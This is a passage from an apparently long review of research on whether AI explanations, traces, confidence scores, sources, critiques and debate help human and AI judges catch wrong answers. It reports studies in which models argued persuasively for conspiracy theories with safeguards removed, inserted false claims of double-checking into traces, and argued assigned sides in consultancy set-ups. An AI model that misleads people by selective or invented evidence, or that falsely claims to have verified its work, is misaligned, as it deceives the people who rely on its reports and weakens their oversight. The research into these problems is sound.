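| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates, which would change each d′ by less than a tenth.

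Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong, and that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers whether right or wrong. The table doesn't support this conclusion. People who read the full trace told right answers from wrong as well as those who read the two-sided explanation. Full-trace readers accepted many more correct answers than the answer-only group did, and nearly the same share of wrong ones.

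The two-sided and summary groups both accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, and the trace group did so by a very small margin. Palod and colleagues argue that only the two-sided group did so. They also write that traces and post-hoc explanations increased "false trust", their name for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their own results, false trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3 per cent, compared with between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the four groups with explanations.

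People given the trace do seem to accept answers more readily than people given the two-sided explanation. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, they would accept about seven more of each, so both groups had the same accuracy, 60.4 per cent. On these figures, the two-sided explanation suits an organisation that worries about accepting wrong answers, and the trace suits one that worries mostly about rejecting correct ones.

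### How much 25 people per condition can show

All of these differences could be chance. If a group gives n verdicts on correct answers and n on wrong ones, the variance of its d′ is roughly

H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. With 25 people and four answers of each kind, n is about 100. For the full trace, the two terms are 0.019 and 0.016, so the standard error of d′ is the square root of 0.035, or 0.19. The other groups have similar errors, and the difference between any two groups has a standard error of about 0.26.

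The full trace's advantage over the answer alone was 0.42 (95 per cent interval about −0.09 to 0.93), and the two-sided explanation's was 0.38 (−0.13 to 0.89). Both intervals treat the verdicts as independent and ignore variation from the choice of problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even the difference in c between the trace and the two-sided explanation, 0.20, is only about one and a half standard errors.

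All four groups with explanations still discriminated better than the answer-only group, by 0.33 on average, with a standard error of about 0.21. Explanations are therefore unlikely to have seriously harmed discrimination in this study, and a sizeable benefit is possible. The researchers would have needed around 85 people per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4, and thousands to distinguish a d′ of 0.57 from one of 0.54.

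Smaller slices of the data deserve even less weight. Before each answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with time or couldn't solve the problem at all. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of their ability. On problems that people said they might solve, the two-sided group was indeed the most accurate, at 64.0 per cent. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, the trace group came first:

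| | Verdicts correct on problems people couldn't solve |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 56.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 58.9% |

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes to 83 per cent of the post-hoc explanations, although the model that wrote them had not produced the answers, and to only 56.5 per cent of the full traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they did not, the figures were 36 and 67 per cent.

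People rated each trace after judging the answer, so someone who had just rejected an answer had an obvious reason to call its trace unhelpful. The ratings therefore don't prove that satisfying traces are dangerous.

Two other studies examined whether the form of the reasoning matters. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had people check facts and found no significant effect of how the reasoning appeared on the screen. People responded more to how reliable it was. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT. Some saw only the AI's answer, some read the full trace first, and some saw a summary beside the answer. Those who saw a summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer. The study had more than four times as many participants as Palod and colleagues' study, so this result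 is a reason to doubt that summaries have much effect.

### Law-school questions and picture puzzles

One experiment did find a large benefit. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The team picked questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw only the answer, and the others also saw either a written explanation from ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability ChatGPT-5 gave each option.

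| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Recovery" here means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. A student who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong option doesn't count as recovering, so the recovery rate doesn't give the false-alarm rate that d′ requires.

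The recovery rate, which is how often students chose the right answer when ChatGPT's was wrong, limits how many wrong answers they could have accepted. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations recovered 47.5 per cent of the time, so they accepted at most 52.5 per cent of the wrong answers. They also accepted 89.2 per cent of the right answers, which makes their d′ at least 1.2. To discriminate as well, the answer-only group would have had to accept only about 20 per cent of the wrong answers. Since those students recovered just 27.5 per cent of the time, they would have had to choose some other wrong option more than half the time, which is hard to believe of people who accepted 62.5 per cent of the right answers. The explanations therefore very probably improved discrimination on these questions.

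The prompt may explain why explanations helped in Cohen and colleagues' study, when Bansal and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from explanations on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice, saying what it meant and how it related to the argument, and showed students the unedited text. Students could compare the model's case for its chosen answer with what it had written about the other three. This is closer to a worked comparison than to a one-sided justification, and it also helps students solve the question. Showing some students only the passage about the chosen answer would test this idea.

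The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. The recovery figures are based on four wrong answers and 20 students per condition. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so at least one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues got quite different results with RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could revise their answer after each step.

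| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Reading its explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which stayed at 33.7 per cent when the AI was wrong.

A second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20. The group without help solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the four groups with an AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them. Students who read a language model's explanation chose its answer 84.2 per cent of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they recovered only 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw probabilities.

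That gap is only weak evidence against the written explanations, because the test across the four groups gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The groups also differed in more than the explanation. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised image network, so the team had to choose separate sets of puzzles to get six right and four wrong answers from each. Students may have found one set of errors easier to correct.

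Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, while an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. The model, the quality of the explanations and the puzzles all changed at the same time, as they acknowledge, so their experiments can't isolate the cause.

### Diagnoses, and the pull of a bare wrong answer

Medical students have more expertise than most participants in these studies, and they often begin with their own opinion. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students judge 15 real cases each. For every case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4 per cent of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the clinical reasons for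 it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white-cell count.

Wrong recommendations did most of their harm even without an explanation. Among students whose own first diagnosis was right, the average probability they gave the correct diagnosis was 79.9 per cent before they saw wrong advice. It fell 44 points, to 35.7 per cent, after a wrong recommendation alone, and was another 14 points lower, at 21.3 per cent, when the recommendation came with reasons.

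Explanations helped when students started with the wrong diagnosis and the AI was right. The probability they assigned to the correct diagnosis rose from 8.4 per cent to 74.6 per cent when the AI gave only a recommendation, and to 88.4 per cent when it also gave reasons.

The paper's headline figures need some untangling. Its abstract reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, and the introduction adds a net gain of 3.2 points. Those numbers don't fit together:

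0.73 × 4.3 − 0.27 × 4.6 = 1.9

The results section gives 6.0 and 4.4 instead, and these do produce the stated net:

0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2

"Accuracy" here means the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis. Based on the second pair of figures, explanations would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 42 per cent of the time.

To see whether students gave the advice too much weight, Khanna and colleagues asked how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change of mind. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability p and an AI with accuracy μ then recommends it, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

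pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

on the assumption that the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. A student who starts at 40 per cent should move to about 88 per cent if the AI is right 73 per cent of the time. A student who moves further is treating the AI as more accurate than it is.

| | Implied accuracy, no explanation | Implied accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
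| AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students gave the AI too much credit even without explanations. They gave right advice more credit than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Explanations raised the credit given to right and wrong advice by about the same amount, 4.3 and 3.4 points, as one would expect if explanations mainly made students more willing to follow the AI's advice.

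Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations eroded students' ability to separate good advice from bad. They base this on an index of how differently students changed their minds after right and wrong advice. They report in the text that the index fell by 0.013, but in the note under the table that it rose from 0.204 to 0.258. Students changed their minds more after wrong advice than after right advice, presumably because wrong advice more often contradicted what they already thought. Neither result would settle the matter, because a wider gap would not mean better discrimination.

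Designers who show uncertainty to keep people cautious may not get that effect. Half the students saw the advice as probabilities over several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance.

### When the judge is another model

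Companies increasingly have one AI model check another's work. Explanations move these judges too, though the direction varies.

Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. One customer, for example, wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence always included a review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied whether the models saw no reasoning trace, a four-step summary, or a trace that went through every requirement. The most elaborate version also included a claim that the broken requirement had been double-checked.

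The false claims of checking misled almost none of the judges. With the detailed traces, the judges accepted none of the wrong recommendations. But they were already suspicious without a trace, and with the detailed traces they also accepted fewer correct recommendations, 40 per cent instead of 61, and c rose from 0.94 to 1.59. The most affected model, Qwen3-Next, wrongly rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations without a trace and 96 per cent with the most elaborate one, while two Claude Opus models barely changed.

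Chen and colleagues conclude that d′ stayed roughly flat, between 2.3 and 2.7. That conclusion is shaky because the errors were easy to catch. When judges accept no wrong answers, d′ after the usual correction depends mainly on the number of verdicts. A test with subtler errors would show whether a trace can hide them.

In the main comparison, the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, and judges gave this as their reason for about 60 per cent of the wrongful rejections. Once the researchers labelled the reviews, that complaint disappeared, and Qwen3-Next's rate of wrongful rejections under the most elaborate trace fell from 96 to 65 per cent. Even then, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew. They seemed to require that a review confirm each claim in the trace, and to reject the recommendation when none did.

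With equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the caution prompted by the detailed trace prevented about 7 accepted errors per 1,000 items but caused 105 more wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile only if an accepted error is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found the opposite shift in 14 models that judge answers about images. Plausible explanations made the models reject correct answers about 11 points less often, and wrong answers less often by a similar amount. The models became more willing to accept answers, with no clear average change in how well they told right from wrong. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question moved the criterion c by 0.08 towards rejection, so the models were responding to the content of the explanations. One of the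 14, GPT-5.6 Luna, did tell right from wrong better with explanations, but they misled it on a second set of questions.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong, asked them to verify its claims, and gave them the decisive evidence, so a longer trace meant more claims to verify. Nobody has tested people on the same restaurant items, so we don't know whether a human reviewer would become as suspicious as Qwen3-Next or as trusting as the people who read Theta's explanations.

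## Whether a confidence score would do the same job

If an explanation's only purpose is to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a confidence score might work better. A model could mark its high-confidence answers "95 per cent" and its guesses "20 per cent". A judge could read the score in a second, without knowing the subject or being swayed by good writing.

An organisation could also check the numbers in advance, on a batch of questions with known answers, and then work out where to set the bar. If C_miss and C_reject are again the costs of missing an error and of rejecting a right answer, the judge should accept an answer whenever its probability p of being right satisfies

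p > C_miss / (C_miss + C_reject)

If missing an error costs nine times as much as rejecting a right answer, the bar is 90 per cent.

Software could apply this rule without a judge. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to their picture puzzles would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise used the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reuses those students' answers, so the rule still needs a test on new answers.

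### A calibrated score can be useless

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so 80 per cent of the answers marked 80 per cent are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated score. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

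Two invented models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Both are perfectly calibrated:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80% on all 100 answers | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 |
| Right answers at each score | 80 of 100 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers above a bar of 50% | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers above a bar of 50% | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
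| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Model A's score gives the judge no way to pick out the 20 errors. By contrast, a model that marked every right answer 51 per cent and every wrong one 50 per cent would be badly calibrated, but a judge who noticed the pattern could separate them perfectly. The case for using a confidence score therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration mainly helps the judge decide how high a score to require before accepting an answer.

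### Trust improved but accuracy didn't

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of both scores and explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. Some workers had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction, but this made no clear difference.

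Workers who saw the AI's confidence score chose its answer more often when the score was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see it followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people trust the AI in the right cases, but didn't significantly change their final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so those who rightly doubted a prediction had no better answer to replace it with.

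The task also left little room for improvement. With only two possible answers, the AI's confidence never falls below 50 per cent, so someone who has only the score should accept every prediction.

In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The chart affected neither when they trusted the AI nor how accurate they were, though an experiment with only nine people could easily miss a useful effect. In principle, the workers could have judged the AI's confidence from the chart, because bars that nearly cancel out mean an uncertain prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people only checked whether the biggest bars looked sensible.

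### What people take from a model's words

The best evidence for the objection comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study compared a model's own confidence with the confidence of people who read its explanations, measuring how well each separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

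For multiple choice, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true". People saw the question, the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. These are the areas under the curve:

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
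|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People's, after ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People's, after wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The models' own confidence converts to a d′ of about 1, compared with about a third for people who read ordinary explanations. People's confidence was also worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.29 versus 0.10 to 0.15 for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

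Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations for another 179 people. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or similar words, followed by long reasons, short reasons or none. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. The average area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the opening words regardless of the model's confidence, so a low-confidence answer was as likely to begin with "I am sure" as a high-confidence one.

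To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording already matched. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at 65 per cent or below and "sure" above 75 per cent. The last row of the table shows the result. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. But the average for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.649, and another experiment with differently worded explanations produced similar gains.

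Even with matched wording, people did worse at telling right answers from wrong than they would have by copying the model's confidence score.

Although matched wording helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, it didn't change the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

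### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to convey their confidence in ordinary prose. Their method, listener-aware fine-tuning, has five steps:

1. A speaker model writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, saying how sure it is and why.
2. Software blanks out the answer in each response.
3. A listener model, with instructions to pretend it knows nothing about the world, decides from the phrasing alone whether to accept the response.
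4. The researchers rank the responses to each question. Correct responses that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected share first place. Correct but rejected responses come next, and wrong but accepted ones come last.
5. Training makes the speaker more likely to write the higher-ranked response of each pair and less likely to write the other.

After training, Mistral-7B named the wrong film in answer to a question about Michelle Pfeiffer but added that it wasn't too sure. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it put its confidence at 100 per cent and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Training with a listener raised the area under the curve for the listener's verdicts by an average of 21 points across three models, much more than training that rewarded only correct answers.

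Five people then judged the answers Mistral-7B gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The researchers dropped the questions whose answers people already knew. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| d′ | 0.27 | 1.10 |
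| c | −0.85 | −0.33 |

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is what a good explanation should achieve. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the gain in d′ has a standard error of about 0.45. The model also declined to answer a quarter of the questions in the main test, and some of the gain may come from these, because rejecting "I don't know" takes no discernment.

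A later paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), changes the reward. It has the model state its confidence as a number, and combines a reward for correct answers with a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.04 at 20 per cent. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy held up, even on kinds of question outside the training data. The penalty also favours discrimination. In the invented example, the average penalty per answer would be 0.16 for Model A and 0.07 for Model B.

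Rewarding accurate numbers doesn't account for how readers interpret words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is closer to LACIE because it estimates the spread of probabilities that different readers would infer from the same response. It can therefore identify a phrase as ambiguous when half of them read it as "almost certain" and half as "probably".

### Do current models know when they are wrong?

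Expressing doubt helps only if the model doubts the answers that are likely to be wrong, and hedging did little to help the judges in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published areas under the curve, which measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an area of 0.71 that is wrong a quarter of the time. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52 per cent of its right ones. With an area of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28 per cent of them, and the share becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

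Some of those published figures come from older models such as GPT-4, and newer models may do better. Yona and colleagues suspect the improvement is limited. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at distinguishing the facts they have learned from those they haven't.

Some leading models still guess more than half the time when they don't know the answer to a factual question. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 per cent of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November report by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra on the same test, so knowing many facts doesn't stop a model from guessing at the rest.

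A low guessing rate wouldn't prove that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, because a model that never answered anything would score zero. The guessing rate is like a false-alarm rate for the model's decision to answer, so measuring discrimination also requires knowing how often the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

A model's guessing rate matters even to a judge who sees no confidence score. If a model usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, the fact that it answered is some evidence that the answer is right. That evidence is much weaker if the model usually guesses.

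*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as expected calibration error (ECE), which researchers first developed for classifiers, miss many calibration failures in agents. Agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their work or ask for help.

### What a number leaves out

The main reply to the objection is that a judge who relies on a score has to trust the model's assessment of itself, which comes from the same knowledge as the answer. If a model is confident in something false, it will give a wrong answer with a high score, and good calibration on average won't show which of its high-scoring answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them, but the judge sometimes already has that knowledge.

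Suppose a model recommends penicillin for a patient with 95 per cent confidence. The patient once reacted badly to penicillin at another hospital, and a nurse who was there remembers it, but the record doesn't mention it. If the model explains that the drug is safe because the record lists no allergies, the nurse can see the mistake. From the score alone, the nurse can tell only that about one in twenty such recommendations is wrong.

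As a defender of scores might point out, the nurse can combine the score with what she knows, and if she already has the allergy in mind, she needs no explanation. An explanation helps when it states the assumption behind the answer and so reminds her of something she hadn't thought to apply. The example therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that evidence should add something to a score when the judge knows something relevant that the model doesn't.

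The studies that favour scores hardly test this claim, because their judges had little knowledge to add. Most of the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately excluded answers that people knew. Zhang and colleagues told half of their workers the person's marital status, which the AI lacked, and it made no significant difference. But their AI was 84 per cent accurate with that fact and 83 per cent without it, so the workers' extra knowledge added almost no predictive value.

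Written explanations did far better than probabilities on Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions, which fits the reply better. But the explanations also helped students solve the questions, so this result doesn't show that students contributed knowledge the model lacked.

A better experiment would give half the judges background notes containing facts the model didn't have, some of which contradict its confident answers. The notes should also include many irrelevant facts, so that judges don't know which ones matter. Within each half, some judges would see only the answer, and others would also see a calibrated score, the evidence behind the answer, or both. The evidence should have the same neutral tone for right and wrong answers, because differences in tone might convey the model's confidence.

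Judges would rate how likely each answer is to be right. The researchers would compare the areas under the curve and separately examine the errors the model made confidently. If the sampling error is similar to that in Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, each group would need about 70 people, each judging ten right and ten wrong answers, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra gain of 0.4 in d′ among judges with notes.

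If a confidence score is enough on its own, adding evidence to it should make no difference, whether or not judges have the notes. If the reply is correct, adding evidence should help mainly the judges who have the notes. If it helped equally with and without the notes, the evidence would be helping in some other way, perhaps by exposing reasoning errors that anyone can spot.

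## Sources, counter-arguments and checkable proofs

A judge who could not have found the answer alone needs an explanation that offers a check they can actually carry out. Four forms of explanation offer different checks:

| Form | What the judge can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and quotations | Whether the source supports the claim | The source is wrong, or the answer leaves something out |
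| Critique | Whether the flaw it names is really there | The critic invents flaws or misses real ones |
| Debate | Whether each side can answer the other's points | One side argues better, whichever is right |
| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what it should | The proof is valid but proves something else |

### Sources that people open

Someone claims that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as was used to build it. An AI says this is false. A judge who knows nothing about wind power can check by reading the source, which shows that the claim comes from a misquotation. The original text said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

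This was one of eight claims that Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave to 208 people in *Show me the evidence* (2026). Each claim came with a model's verdict, the model's certainty, and two documents that people could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. People chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

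In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own study, 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Putting the text on the same screen probably helped, though paid participants with only one task may also read more than busy users. Explanations partly replaced reading, as 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations.

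The last two columns below follow from the published rates, counting "do more research" as a rejection.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. With around 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.3 in d′. It also can't show how much the documents helped, because everyone had them. Someone who wants more research hasn't necessarily decided the verdict is wrong.

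People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). The same experiment appears as a chapter of Jingyi Sun's PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis is not independent evidence.

A link to a source can't show what an answer leaves out, because an omitted claim has no sentence to attach a link to. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into single claims, matches them, and lists the relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted. It also marks claims in the answer that the papers don't seem to support.

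Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary display, which linked sentences to passages in the papers, for the other. Their average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary display. But they edited both drafts about equally, with scores of 0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no edits. They clicked more often with PaperTrail (12 times on average, compared with 8), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.137).

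The conditions discouraged checking. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and each new answer took around 90 seconds to appear. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how well researchers tell correct statements from false ones. Someone who corrects the only false number in a draft will look almost as reliant as someone who changes nothing. A better test would be to plant known errors in the drafts, then count how many the researchers fix and how many correct sentences they make wrong.

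### Critiques and invented flaws

A judge who has a source still has to find the error, and a critique shows them where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and, on most tasks, were better at criticising their own work, even though their work was harder to fault.

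The number of flaws found is only half of what matters, because a critic that objects to everything will find them all. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a judge rejects every answer that a critic objects to:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to wrong answers (of 20) | 16 | 18 |
| Objects to right answers (of 80) | 24 | 48 |
| Hit rate H | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.10 |
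| d′ | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Critic B catches more errors, but its objections are a worse guide to which answers are wrong. A judge who checks each objection can do better than the results in either column. A good critique makes that checking possible by naming a particular sentence or line of code.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) measured both how many real bugs were caught and how many false ones were reported. The models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they were better at telling real bugs from false ones.

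### One adviser, arguing an assigned side

An adviser who wants to win can provide both sources and critiques. Researchers study this case with a set-up called consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is right half the time. The judge can ask questions and then chooses between two answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right instead of being right.

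In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show how persuasive such an adviser can be. In a series of experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then talked with a language model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

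| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the model was about equally persuasive in both directions. A fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people more when it argued for the theories (23.2 points, compared with 17.1 against), and Gemini 3 Pro moved them more when it argued against (25.3, compared with 16.1 for). Grok 4 was about equally persuasive either way. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even among people assigned to hear it argue in favour.

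So persuading someone is poor evidence that an adviser is right. However, very large changes of mind were somewhat more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

People's opinions of the model were no better a guide. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations in which the model argued as instructed, the models that argued against the theories got slightly higher ratings overall.

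Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. It also made the model less persuasive, partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15 per cent of conversations. When it did argue as instructed, it was still 64 per cent as persuasive as the standard model, largely by selecting facts that suggested a false conclusion.

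The instruction therefore made the adviser more honest without making people better at spotting falsehoods. Checking each claim against a source wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because an argument can mislead even when every claim in it is true, if the adviser leaves out facts that the judge needs.

### Adding an opponent

An opponent has a reason to supply those facts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical experiment has four steps:

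1. The experimenters choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a debater.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
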